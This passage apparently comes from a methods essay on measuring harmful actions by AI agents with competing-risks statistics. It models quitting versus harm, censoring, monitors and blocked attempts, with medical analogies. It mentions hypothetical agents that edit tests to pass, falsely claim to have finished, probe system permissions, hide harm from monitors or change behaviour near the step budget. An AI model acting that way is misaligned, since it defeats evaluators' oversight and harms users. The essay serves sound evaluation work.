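The reversal is easier to follow if each outcome is generated in two stages, as Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) suggest in *Understanding competing risks*. The total hazard first determines when an episode ends, and the relative size of the hazards at that moment then determines how it ends. A's episodes end early, but five out of six end in a quit. B's episodes last much longer, and half end in harm. At short budgets the comparison mainly reflects how soon harm occurs, which makes A look worse. At long budgets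 nearly all of A's episodes are over, and the comparison mainly reflects the share of endings that are harmful, which makes B look worse.

From step 8 on, B accumulates harm faster than A, though its harm rate doesn't catch up with A's until step 18. At step 8, only 41% of A's episodes are still running, compared with 87% of B's. A's hazard of 0.02 therefore adds 0.82 percentage points of harm at that step, while B's hazard of 0.01 adds 0.87.

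The harm rates cross earlier when A's quitting hazard is higher. If A quit with probability 0.05 per step instead of 0.10, they would cross between steps 37 and 38, and at 0.20 they would cross between steps 8 and 9. At 0.02 or less they would never cross, because at least half of A's runs would eventually end in harm, compared with half of B's.

With only one kind of ending, a higher hazard at every step means a higher risk by any given time. Sørensen and colleagues note that competing events break this one-to-one link. Wolkewitz, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting and comparing risks in the presence of competing events*, illustrate this with infections that patients catch in the hospital, where discharge ends the chance of catching one. They compare two groups of patients in nine hypothetical scenarios with constant daily rates. In some, both groups have the same daily infection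 rate, but the group that stays longer gets more infections. In others, the daily rates differ but the overall risks are equal, because the group with the higher rate goes home sooner. In the last two, the group with the lower daily rate has the higher overall risk, and the risk curves cross during the stay. Models A and B fit this last pattern, with quitting in place of discharge.

Allignol and colleagues produced a similar crossing in simulations based on a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in dialysis patients with diabetes. They assumed that treatment lowered the hazard of a cardiovascular event by about 10% and the hazard of death from other causes by about 26%, and they also altered the underlying hazards. Although treatment made cardiovascular events less likely at every moment, treated patients eventually had more of them than untreated patients because they stayed alive, and so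 at risk, for longer.

A reversal cannot occur if one model has the lower harm hazard and quits at least as readily at every step, because its harm rate will then be no higher at any budget. Comparisons are difficult when one model has both the higher harm hazard and the higher quitting hazard. Training a model to be generally more persistent, or generally more decisive, may well produce such a pair.

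Evaluators can misread quit rates in the same way. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) describes a hypothetical drug trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of death from one disease and leaves the hazard of death from all other causes unchanged. The share of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from a third to a half, because fewer die of the disease first. Likewise, if a developer halved A's harm hazard to 0.01 and changed nothing else, A's quit rate at 20 steps would rise from 76.9% to 82.1%. An evaluator would be wrong to take this as evidence that the new version is more willing to stop. Wolkewitz and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report a comparison of hazards for every kind of event, together with the cumulative risks.

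### When the simple proportion is correct

The simple proportion of episodes that end in harm is still a sound estimator. It equals the Aalen–Johansen estimate here because every episode is in the denominator, all episodes have the same step budget, and none was cut off early. The 15.4% and 16.6% therefore correctly estimate how often harm occurs within 20 steps when the agent can quit.

One mistake is to treat the proportion as a per-step tendency and conclude from 15.4% and 16.6% that the models are about equally inclined to do harm. A's rate is low because A usually quits, while B's is low because B seldom does harm at any one step. Bouke warns that, in agent evaluations generally, a rate at a single budget cannot be interpreted as a hazard per attempt.

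Another mistake is to apply the harm rate from one step budget to a different one. Suppose a company wants to know the risk over 100 steps and treats them as five blocks of 20, each with the harm rate from the test. It would predict 57% for A and 60% for B, but the true figures are 16.7% and 43.4%. The company has assumed that every episode without harm in one block continues into the next. In fact, 77% of A's episodes quit in the first block, and only 8% enter the second. The prediction for B is closer because two thirds of its episodes continue into the second block.

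The third mistake is dropping the quits, as described above, and the last is pooling episodes with unequal step budgets. Suppose one model costs more to run, so a laboratory gives A five steps in 90% of its episodes and ten in the rest, and does the reverse for B. A's pooled harm rate is 8.3% and B's is 8.7%, even though A does more harm at both budgets, by 7.9% to 4.8% at five steps and by 12.0% to 9.1% at ten. B's pooled rate is higher because more of its episodes had ten steps.

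If the laboratory set the budgets in advance, the Aalen–Johansen estimator corrects for this and, with enough data, recovers 12.0% and 9.1% at ten steps. But it cannot supply information about steps that hardly any episode reached. Stegherr and colleagues compare two treatment groups only up to the shorter of their follow-up times. Because estimates from very small risk sets are unstable, they also repeat the comparison at earlier times, when more patients remain at risk. Small risk sets are a problem for A and B even with equal budgets. If each model runs 100 episodes, about 68 of B's are still running just before step 20, but only nine of A's, so it would be hard to tell whether A's harm hazard really stays at 0.02 that late.

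### Whether total harm is all that matters to a deployer

A company that wants to use one of these models might object that per-step hazards have no practical importance, because it is affected only by the harm that actually occurs. If A quits before doing harm, the company might see no reason to care what A would have done if it had continued.

For a fixed deployment, this is right. Koller and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine, where they regard hazards as the natural way to study causes and treatment effects, but absolute risk as the natural basis for prognosis and medical decisions. If the company will run the agent on the same kinds of tasks for 20 steps, with a working exit and nobody restarting it, it needs $F_E(20)$. On harm alone, it should slightly prefer A, despite A's higher hazard.

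The objection holds only if the deployment matches the test, and the two can differ in ways a company may not see as changes to the model's safety. The table applies the same hazards to several deployments.

| Deployment | Harm with Model A | Harm with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, working exit | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| 100 steps, working exit | 16.7% | 43.4% |
| 20 steps, no exit | 33.2% | 18.2% |
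| 20 steps, user restarts once after a quit | 27.2% | 19.4% |
| 20 steps, up to three restarts | 43.3% | 19.9% |
| 20 steps, restarts without limit | 66.5% | 19.9% |

A longer step budget favors A because few of its episodes are still running after step 20. With 100 steps, the company would see more than two and a half times as much harm from B as from A, even though the two looked alike in the test.

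Removing the ability to quit favors B in the comparison. Bouke distinguishes the probability that an agent tries to stop at a given step from the probability that it actually stops, which are equal only if every attempt succeeds. If A's abort command were broken, as it was for the Claude checkpoint in Bouke's review, A would still try to quit at one step in ten, but its quitting hazard would be zero. Its harm rate over 20 steps would rise to 33.2%, the figure from the Kaplan–Meier calculation, provided that being unable to quit did not change its probability of doing harm at each step.

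Restarts may be the most common of these differences, since a user whose agent gives up will often run it again. Suppose each restart comes with a new budget of 20 steps and the agent has the same chances of doing harm and quitting as it did the first time. A does harm in 15.4% of first attempts and quits in 76.9%. If the user restarts it once after a quit, the second attempt adds 0.769 × 15.4%, or 11.8 points, for a total of 27.2%. B quits in only 16.6% of first attempts, so a restart adds only 2.8 points. A single restart therefore turns a slight advantage for A into a clear disadvantage.

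If the user keeps restarting until the agent does something other than quit, the total is a geometric series:

$$F_E + F_GF_E + F_G^2F_E + \cdots = \frac{F_E}{1-F_G}.$$

Dividing the harm rate by the share of episodes that did not quit gives 66.5% for A and 19.9% for B. These figures correctly forecast harm in a deployment where nobody accepts a quit, although they describe the original test badly. If a script restarts the agent after it quits but limits it to 20 steps in total, A's harm rate is 33.2%, the same as if it could not quit.

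However, a restarted agent may behave differently because it remembers the earlier attempt or because the user tells it to try harder. Bouke reports that on HopRefusalBench, a test of agents that search for information, further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals across ten models. This suggests that decisions to stop can be fragile, although those agents continued searching rather than restarting, and the test did not measure harm. If an agent also becomes less inclined to quit when a user restarts it, A would lose some of its protection within each new attempt, and the restart figures for A in the table would be too low.

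## Which question a comparison of models answers

When both models can quit, Model A is slightly less likely than Model B to take a harmful action within 20 steps (15.4% versus 16.6%). If neither model could quit and nothing else about them changed, A would be much more likely to take one (33.2% versus 18.2%). An evaluator who wants to know which model is safer has to decide which comparison matters. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*.

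Medical statisticians have defined several estimands for treatments that affect both a disease and competing causes of death. In an agent evaluation, the treatment is whatever the evaluator changes, such as the model, the prompt or the tools.

### Comparing harm with quitting allowed

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define the *total effect* as the difference in cumulative incidence between two treatments when competing events can happen as usual. The total effect of replacing B with A is 15.4% − 16.6%, or −1.2 percentage points. This is the estimand for a company whose deployment matches the test, and it is the easiest to estimate. If both models get the same tasks and budget and no runs are cut off early, the evaluator subtracts one proportion from the other without assuming anything about why agents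 quit.

The total effect of a change includes any harm it prevents by making the agent quit sooner. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical trial with 1,000 prostate cancer patients in each group. Over three years, 100 treated patients and 200 untreated ones die of the cancer, while 150 treated and 50 untreated patients die of something else. The treatment lowers the risk of dying of prostate cancer by ten percentage points, but perhaps only because it kills patients in other ways first. A developer could likewise lower a model's harm rate by training it to give up sooner, without making it any less likely to do harm while it works.

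### Comparing harm if nobody could quit

The *controlled direct effect* compares the harm each model would do if it could not quit. For A and B it is 33.2% − 18.2%, or +15.0 points, provided that blocking the exit does not change either model's harm hazard. A company would want this figure for a deployment without a working exit.

Estimates of the two effects can also have opposite signs in real data. *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events* (Rojas-Saunero, Young and colleagues, 2023) uses a Dutch cohort to estimate how giving up smoking affects the risk of dementia over 20 years. The total effect was an increase of 2.1 percentage points, which could arise because people who give up smoking live long enough to develop dementia. The controlled direct effect, with death somehow prevented, was a decrease of 2.7 percentage points. Both confidence intervals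 include zero, so the study does not establish the direction of either effect, but whether giving up smoking appears to raise or lower the risk depends on which estimate an analyst reports.

Young and colleagues use the distinction to decide when a competing event counts as censoring. They define a censoring event as one that leaves the outcome of interest unknown. A quit does this only when the estimand is the controlled direct effect, which depends on what the agent would have done without the exit. An analyst who codes quits as "censored" is therefore choosing that estimand, even if unintentionally.

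### Changes with two parts

Suppose a developer adds two sentences to an agent's instructions, one forbidding it to edit the tests and one inviting it to stop and report if the task looks impossible. Without them, the agent's hazards are 0.02 for harm and 0.01 for quitting. The ban halves the harm hazard to 0.01, and the invitation raises the quitting hazard to 0.10.

| Harm by step 20 | No invitation | Invitation |
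|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30.4% | 15.4% |
| Ban | 16.6% | 8.2% |

Together the two sentences lower the harm rate by 22.2 points. If the developer adds the invitation first, the invitation accounts for 15.0 points and the ban for 7.2. If the ban comes first, it accounts for 13.8 points and the invitation for 8.4. The ban prevents less harm when the invitation is present because the agent then often quits before it would have broken the ban. Stensrud and colleagues call these contributions *separable effects*. The ban's effect is direct because it acts on the event of interest (harm), and the invitation's is indirect because it acts on the competing event (quitting).

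In the medical example, an estrogen drug slows prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone but also promotes blood clots. A trial of the drug fills only two of the four cells, because each patient gets both components or neither, and statisticians need untestable assumptions to fill in the other two. An evaluator can run all four prompts. The agent remains free to quit in every cell, so nobody has to guess what it would have done otherwise. Developers already write prompt components of this kind. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of 12 models, added instructions about quitting to the agents' system prompts.

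The labels "direct" and "indirect" are accurate only if each sentence affects only one ending. *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2021) calls this condition full isolation. The ban could easily violate it, because an agent that may not edit the test has fewer ways to continue and so may quit more. The difference between the two rows would still be the effect of adding the ban, but part of that effect would come from extra quitting. The evaluator can look for this at step 1, when every episode is still running, by checking whether the ban noticeably changes the share of episodes that end in quitting.

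Two whole models seldom differ so neatly. Nobody can build a model with A's readiness to do harm and B's readiness to quit just by recombining the two. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, caution that separable effects have limited scientific meaning when researchers cannot specify meaningful components. Separable effects suit changes to prompts and tools better than a choice between models. For that choice, the evaluator will usually want the total effect or the controlled direct effect.

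Gorfine and Nevo also list an effect restricted to patients who would not have the competing event under either treatment. The agent equivalent would cover only episodes that neither model would quit. An evaluator can give both models the same task, whereas a physician can't observe the same patient under both treatments. But repeated runs of one model on the same task may end differently, so it is unclear which episodes belong in the group.

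Analysts who want a separable direct effect sometimes code competing events as censored, which at best estimates the controlled direct effect. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026) call the difference between the two effects "estimand error" in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*. In the prompt example, the ban would lower harm by 15.0 points if the agent could not quit, compared with 13.8 or 7.2 points when it can. Kawahara and colleagues calculated both effects for many combinations of hypothetical parameters. The difference was negligible where competing events were rare and often substantial where they were common. The effects sometimes had opposite signs, but only when both were close to zero.

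### Why logs cannot show what the quitters would have done

The 15.0-point figure for A and B assumes that quitting is independent of later harm, which cannot be confirmed from a log of steps and endings. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for causes of death. Suppose each episode has two times, the step at which the agent would do harm if it could not quit and the step at which it would quit if it could not do harm. The log contains only the earlier time and the kind of ending. A model in which the two times are independent can always reproduce such data exactly, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

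In Tsiatis's numerical example, animals that would survive one disease for a long time tend to die early of the other. If the first disease were the only risk, 37% would live to age 10, in arbitrary units. The usual calculation, which assumes the diseases are independent, instead gives 14% when the link between them is weak and 0.2% when it is stronger.

An example shows that the error can go in either direction. Suppose an agent runs for up to two steps in each of 100 episodes. It quits at step 1 in 40 episodes and does harm at step 2 in 12 of the other 60. The harm rate with quitting allowed is 12%. One minus Kaplan–Meier gives 20%, because it treats eight of the 40 quitters as if they would have done harm.

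Perhaps the agent quits at step 1 in the runs where it is cautious and treats the contradiction in the tests as a reason to ask before changing anything. Without an exit, it might do harm in only two of those 40 runs, which would bring the total harm rate to 14%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would then be six percentage points too high.

The model may instead quit when it is being reckless. In some runs it takes the quickest way out of a hard task, which is to quit. If it couldn't quit, the quickest way would be to change the test, and it might do that in 24 of the 40 runs it quit. The total would then be 36%, and the Kaplan–Meier figure would be 16 points too low.

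The log is the same in both cases, and alone it only places the answer between 12% and 52%. If two models produced this log, one for each reason, every statistic calculated from it would be the same for both, although one model would do more than twice as much harm as the other without an exit.

More information about each episode can narrow the range. Rojas-Saunero and colleagues explain that the analyst has to measure and adjust for whatever causes both events. An agent's transcript may show one such cause, which is whether the agent had found the contradiction. Suppose it had found the contradiction by step 1 in 50 of the 100 episodes, and quit in 35 of those but in only five of the other 50. Suppose also that nine of the 12 harmful actions came from the 15 continuing episodes in the first group, and three came from the 45 in the second. If quitting is unrelated to later harm within each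 group, the agent would do harm without an exit in 60% of the first group and about 7% of the second, which is 33% overall instead of 20%.

The adjustment accounts only for shared causes that the evaluator has recorded. It also fails if the agent always quits once it has found the contradiction, because no continuing runs remain to represent the ones that stopped. Estimates become unstable well before that point. Kawahara and colleagues found that when nearly all members of some group had the competing event, the variance of this kind of estimate was up to 100 times that of an estimate designed for separable effects.

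*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) offers another way around Tsiatis's result. For two standard families of regression models, it establishes conditions under which covariate data are enough to recover the hidden times. But the analyst then has to assume that the data follow one of those families.

### Removing the exit and running the test again

An evaluator can prevent an agent from quitting by removing the tool that lets it stop, whereas a physician cannot prevent prostate cancer patients from dying of other causes. The evaluator can randomly assign episodes to versions with and without the tool and count the harm in each. If both models run without the tool, the difference between their harm rates is the controlled direct effect for that way of preventing quitting. Estimating it this way does not require assuming that quitting is independent of harm.

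The experiment still may not show what the quitters in the original test would have done. An agent that knows it cannot quit may behave differently from the first step. It may cheat sooner because it has no other way to end a hopeless task, or it may work more carefully. The evaluator can check for an immediate change by comparing harm at step 1 with and without the exit. No agent can have quit before step 1, so earlier quitting cannot explain a difference. But some agents might do harm at step 1 only because they could not use that step to quit.

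In another design, the agent can still try to quit, but the test software records the first attempt, replies that stopping is not possible and lets the episode continue. The agent's experience is the same as in the original test until that reply, so the evaluator observes exactly the runs that would have ended. In the 100-episode example, this would show whether two or 24 of those 40 runs go on to harm. However, the design measures harm after a refusal, which an agent may treat as pressure to finish by any means.

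The design should match the deployment. Removing the quit tool resembles a system that never gave the agent a way to quit, while refusing an attempt to quit resembles a user telling the agent to keep going.

### Regression models for several endings

Evaluators often compare many models on tasks of varying difficulty, and regression lets them estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The oldest approach is to fit a separate *cause-specific* regression for each ending, treating the other endings as censored. With this approach, the hazard ratio for A relative to B is 2 for harm and 10 for quitting.

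Agents act in discrete steps, so a *multinomial logit* is a natural alternative. The analyst makes one row of data for every step at which an episode was at risk, and records whether the episode continued, ended in harm or ended in quitting. With x = 1 for Model A and x = 0 for Model B, the model is

$$\log\frac{e_t}{1-h_t}=\alpha_t+\beta x,\qquad \log\frac{g_t}{1-h_t}=\gamma_t+\delta x.$$

The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_t$ let the baseline chances vary from step to step, while $\beta$ and $\delta$ measure how A differs from B. Tasks with a permitted solution need a third equation for completion. The model estimates all the probabilities together, so they add up to one.

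The exponential of β is (0.02/0.88)/(0.01/0.98), or 2.23. It is larger than the hazard ratio of 2 because the logit compares harm with carrying on, and A carries on less often than B. For quitting, the corresponding exponential is 11.1 and the hazard ratio is 10. The two measures are close when most episodes continue past each step, but they differ more if an evaluator uses coarse steps at which many episodes end.

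Researchers have already fitted the single-ending version of the model to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used logistic regression, with one row of data for each agent at each step, to study when agents first claim a reward. Bouke thinks extending this to several competing endings would take little extra work.

The *Fine–Gray model* takes a different route and models the *subdistribution hazard*. This is the share of episodes without harm so far that end in harm at a given step, where "without harm so far" includes episodes that have already ended in quitting:

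$$\lambda_t=\frac{e_t\,R(t-1)}{1-F_E(t-1)}.$$

The subdistribution hazard keeps episodes that have quit in its denominator, although they can no longer do harm. *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) explains why this works. The subdistribution hazard is the ordinary harm hazard multiplied by a "reduction factor", the share of episodes in the enlarged denominator that are still running. This factor starts at one and falls as episodes quit. The analyst can calculate the cumulative incidence of harm from the subdistribution hazard alone, without a separate model for quitting.

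| | Model A | Model B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm hazard, every step | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 2.00 |
| Subdistribution hazard, step 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 2.00 |
| Subdistribution hazard, step 8 | 0.0091 | 0.0093 | 0.98 |
| Subdistribution hazard, step 20 | 0.0021 | 0.0081 | 0.26 |
| Cumulative incidence of harm at step 20 | 15.4% | 16.6% | 0.93 |

The ratio of subdistribution hazards drops below one because A's reduction factor falls much faster than B's.

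The standard Fine–Gray model assumes that the ratio of subdistribution hazards is constant over time. Putter and colleagues note that this assumption and the matching one for cause-specific hazards typically cannot both hold. Here the cause-specific ratio is constant, so the Fine–Gray assumption fails. Fitted to a very large sample, the model would give a ratio of about 0.94 with a budget of 20 steps and about 1.7 with a budget of five. Gorfine and Nevo describe the same problem for ordinary hazard regression. When the true ratio changes over time, the single fitted value depends on the length of follow-up, so it doesn't apply to a study with a different length.

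### The dispute over Fine–Gray

Paul Allison, writing for Statistical Horizons, argues that the Fine–Gray model is not valid for causal inference. He simulated 10,000 cases with two competing events and two correlated variables, each of which affected only one event. For the variable that had no effect on the first event, the estimated effect on that event was −0.009 in the cause-specific model and −0.214, which was highly significant, in the Fine–Gray model. When Allison added an unmeasured cause of both events, both methods gave biased results, and the Fine–Gray estimates were usually worse.

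Defenders of the Fine–Gray model argue that an effect on a cause-specific hazard does not translate into an effect on cumulative incidence, which the model addresses directly. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* sets out this argument. Allison accepts that the model can be useful for prediction, though cause-specific models can also produce these predictions.

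If a prompt encourages quitting but does not change the harm hazard, a Fine–Gray analysis would show that it reduces harm. Allison's objection applies if a reader concludes that the prompt made the agent less inclined to do harm. But the prompt would still reduce the share of episodes that end in harm, which the Fine–Gray model describes, so the two sides are mostly defending different estimands.

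The subdistribution hazard ratio is awkward even for readers who want cumulative incidence. Jay, Eskander and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*, advise using it mainly for the direction of an effect and taking the size of the risk from cumulative incidence at fixed times. For A and B, even the direction depends on the budget. An evaluator who has run every episode to the same budget can calculate cumulative incidence directly from the counts and use a multinomial logit to adjust for the tasks, so the Fine–Gray model adds little.

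### Whether a hazard ratio is a causal effect

Some statisticians also object to interpreting cause-specific hazard ratios causally. Young and colleagues point out that the hazard at any step after the first is calculated only among those who have lasted that long, and the treatment may have affected who they are. So even if random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, those who remain in each group may not be.

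Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, illustrate the problem with a trial in which half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk. The treatment halves the hazard for both carriers and non-carriers. By time 5, carriers make up 27% of the surviving treated patients but only 12% of the surviving untreated ones, because the treatment has kept more of them alive. The overall hazard ratio therefore drifts from 0.5 toward 1 before returning to 0.5, although the benefit to each kind of patient never changes. Tempting tasks could have the same effect in an agent test as the genetic risk has in the trial. If one model quits those tasks early and another does not, the two will be working on different mixtures of tasks by step 10.

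In *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time-to-Event Data*, Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) defend a causal reading of the whole hazard function. In a randomized trial with one kind of event, two groups with different hazard functions must have different survival curves, and everyone agrees that this difference in survival is causal. They concede that the hazard ratio at a single late moment mixes the treatment's effect at that moment with its earlier effects on who survived.

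Trials of two cancer drugs, vandetanib and abiraterone, show why researchers would want to keep using hazards. Larger proportions of the treated patients had adverse events, but these patients stayed on treatment longer because their disease progressed later, which left more time for adverse events to occur. The estimated hazard ratios showed no statistically significant increase in the rate of adverse events.

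Gorfine and Nevo agree that hazards are essential for estimation, but want researchers to state which causal effect they want to estimate. Bartlett and colleagues accept a causal reading at the population level, but suggest that differences in risk at chosen times may be easier to interpret correctly. On either view, A's hazard ratio of 2 means that A does harm at twice B's rate among the episodes each still has running. It would show that A's rate of harm on any given task is twice B's only if the tasks were alike or the analyst had compared the models task by task.

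These disagreements matter less when evaluators report every ending, as Wolkewitz and colleagues advise. Jay and colleagues recommend giving results from both kinds of regression where feasible, and Rojas-Saunero and colleagues suggest also reporting the total effect on the competing event. For A and B, that means publishing the hazard ratios (2 for harm and 10 for quitting) alongside the differences at 20 steps (−1.2 points for harm and +60.3 points for quitting). Medical researchers often leave out even the basic counts. Rojas-Saunero and colleagues reviewed studies of the causes of dementia and found that most did not explicitly report how many participants had died.

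## What the logs must satisfy: steps, censoring, blocked attempts and mixed scenarios

The estimates so far start from an existing log of steps and endings. Before a log exists, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a step, which endings count as quitting and what to do with runs that crash. These decisions affect the hazards, and some can change which model looks worse.

### Choosing the step

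Suppose two coding agents each have a 1% chance of doing harm at every tool call. One makes one call per turn and completes six turns a minute. The other makes four calls per turn and completes one turn a minute.

| Harm hazard | One call per turn | Four calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Per tool call | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Per turn | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Per minute | 0.059 | 0.039 |

The agents are equally harmful per tool call, but the one that makes four calls in a turn looks about four times as harmful per turn and safer per minute. No general factor converts one unit to another, because the number of calls in a turn differs between models and can change during an episode. Bouke counted 17 different units in published evaluations and says evaluators must choose the unit in advance and apply it the same way in every condition.

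The unit also determines how many calls a budget allows. With 20 turns each and no quitting, the agent that makes one call per turn would do harm in 18% of episodes. The agent that makes four calls per turn would get 80 calls and do harm in 55%. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets evaluators limit turns, messages, tokens, cost, clock time or working time, which excludes time spent waiting. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that one turn often produces several messages, since each tool call returns its own. If the instructions take up two messages, a limit of 30 messages gives the one-call agent 14 turns and the four-call agent fewer than six.

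The tool call is a natural unit of time when agents do harm through tools, but a company that rents out agents by the hour may care more about minutes. An evaluator can postpone the choice by logging every call in order, with its turn number and the time. If an agent edits the test file and alerts a person in the same turn, an evaluator who logged only turns can't tell which came first and needs a rule for ties. The cautious rule is to count these turns as harm.

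### What counts as quitting

An agent can stop in ways that don't clearly count as safe quitting. The codes below follow from the definitions used so far and from Bouke's scheme, but an evaluator could justify different ones.

| What happens | Code | What else to log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declines the task before its first tool call | Safe quitting at step 1 | Whether it should have accepted the task |
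| The agent tries to stop, but the test software carries on | Still running | The attempt, and that it failed |
| The provider's filter blocks a response and the run ends | A separate competing event | The reason for the block |
| The agent stops using tools without explanation | Still running, until a preset number of idle turns | How the software responded |
| The agent falsely claims to have finished | A separate competing event | The result of checking the claim |

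An agent that refuses at the start could have done harm at step 1, so it belongs in that step's risk set. If steps are counted by tool calls, a refusal written as an ordinary message has no step number, but the evaluator can give it the number the next call would have had.

When the software ignores an attempt to stop, the agent can still do harm, so the episode has not ended. Bouke records the failed attempt in a separate field.

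Whether an agent has quit can also depend on how the test software responds. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, Inspect's standard agent loop urges a model to continue if it doesn't call a tool, provided the evaluator has given the model a tool for submitting its answer. Without that tool, the loop ends the run, so a turn that would otherwise be idle becomes an ending. Bouke's definition of safe stopping is narrower. It requires the agent to declare the task infeasible or escalate to a human, and then take no further action, so an agent that sends a notification and keeps working has not quit.

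Provider blocks are a newer complication. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes safety classifiers in Claude 5 models that can decline a request. Inspect gives such a block its own stop reason, but by default it scores whatever the agent has produced. That score is typically zero, the same as for an ordinary failure. The evaluator can instead have another model take over, such as Claude Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5, but then Opus 4.8 may be responsible for any later harmful action. An evaluator studying Fable 5 alone should end the episode at the handover, while one studying the whole product can let it continue.

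The harm estimate does not depend on how an evaluator divides harmless endings into types. The cumulative incidence of harm uses only the harm hazard and the share of episodes still running, and neither changes when the evaluator relabels a quit as a provider block. In the earlier example with 100 episodes, suppose six of the 16 quits at step 1 were provider blocks. The estimate for quitting falls from 41% to 35%, but the estimate for harm stays at 14%. Coding the six blocks as censored would raise the harm estimate to 14.8%. Counting a false claim of completion as a harmful action would also change it.

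### When censoring is harmless

A step budget fixed in advance is harmless because it cuts off every remaining episode at the same step, whatever the agent was doing. Bouke calls this administrative censoring. Censoring is *informative* when the reason an episode was cut off is related to what would have happened next. The Aalen–Johansen estimator does not correct for informative censoring.

A network failure that hits runs at random loses data but doesn't bias the estimate. An agent can also crash a test by what it does, and those crashes can cause bias. Suppose an agent has two steps in each of 100 episodes. At step 1 it starts probing the system's permissions in 20 of them, and half of those runs crash. At step 2 it does harm in five of the ten surviving runs with probing, and in none of the 80 runs without it. If nothing had crashed, and the lost runs had gone like the other runs with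 probing, the harm rate would have been 10%. Treating the crashes as censoring gives 5/90, or 5.6%, because it amounts to assuming that the crashed runs would have had the same harm rate as all the surviving runs, most of which had no probing.

Rerunning crashed episodes until they finish does not correct the estimated harm rate. Each new run has the same chance of probing and crashing, so the expected harm rate among finished runs is still 5.6%, even with all 100 results. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this problem and advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from the rest. Inspect leaves crashed runs unscored by default, but it can score what the agent did before the crash.

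How to code a crash depends on the deployment. If the same behavior would also crash the deployed system and end the run, the crash is a competing event, and the cumulative incidence of harm is 5/100, or 5%. If the crash is a quirk of the test software, the run is censored, and the censoring is probably informative. An evaluator who knows nothing about the ten lost runs can still report bounds, from 5% if none would have ended in harm to 15% if all would have. Readers can't calculate these bounds unless the evaluator reports the number of crashes. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the headline score.

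Some runs also end early because the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once, fills up. Agents that read long files or keep rerunning tests fill it sooner. If the deployed agent will have the same window and stop when it is full, a full window is a competing event. If the deployed system will summarize old text and carry on, the evaluator should code a full window as censoring and be wary of the result, because persistent agents may be the ones most likely to cheat.

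Token and cost limits raise the same problem when the analyst counts steps in turns. A limit of 500,000 tokens is fixed in advance, but a wordy agent reaches it in fewer turns than a terse one. Inspect still scores a run that hits any of its limits, nearly always as incorrect, so an analyst cannot tell these runs from failures by their scores alone.

Cutoffs are most informative when the agent's behavior triggers them directly, as when an evaluator or a monitor halts a run that looks dangerous. Coding these halts as a competing event, as Bouke does for monitors, is right if the deployed system will have the same monitor. If evaluators halted the runs only to protect their own test, they removed the episodes closest to harm, and any estimate of harm for the unmonitored agent will probably be too low. A monitor that only watches doesn't end episodes, but the log will contain too few harmful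 actions if the agent hides them from the monitor.

### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that knows how many steps it has left may act on that knowledge. Suppose an agent that cannot quit does harm with probability 0.01 at each step except the last two, where the probability is 0.10. Its harm rate is 25.3% with a budget of 10 steps and 32.4% with a budget of 20.

Each test's results are reliable only for its own step budget. Using the 20-step runs to estimate harm by step 10 under a ten-step budget gives 9.6% instead of 25.3%, because agents with 20 steps are not yet near the end. Using the ten-step runs and assuming that their final hazard of 0.10 continues gives a prediction of 73.9% harm by step 20. Bouke therefore wants evaluators to report whether they disclosed the budget, and proposes testing each budget with and without disclosure. Hiding the budget makes agents less likely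 to change their behavior as the end approaches, though they might still guess that time is running short.

### Attempts that the environment blocks

An agent may also try something forbidden and fail, for instance because it lacks permission to edit a file. Bouke does not treat a blocked attempt as an ending, since the agent can try again. He splits the harm hazard into the chance that the agent makes an attempt at a step, $a_t$, and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, $b_t$:

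$$e_t = a_t b_t.$$

The equation is exact. Dividing attempts by episodes at risk gives $a_t$, dividing successes by attempts gives $b_t$, and the number of attempts cancels when the two are multiplied. Model A's harm hazard of 0.02 could have arisen in either of these ways:

| | Mostly blocked | Never blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt, a | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance that it succeeds, b | 0.2 | 1 |
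| Harm hazard, e | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attempts per 1,000 steps at risk | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 steps at risk | 20 | 20 |
| Harm by step 20 if nothing is blocked | 49.4% | 15.4% |

A log that records only successful actions looks the same in both columns. The last row keeps A's quitting hazard at 0.10 and assumes that the agent would make attempts just as often if they always succeeded. Under those assumptions, moving the mostly blocked agent to a system with looser permissions would raise the harm rate from 15.4% to 49.4%. An evaluator can detect the difference by logging blocked attempts, as a few studies have done.

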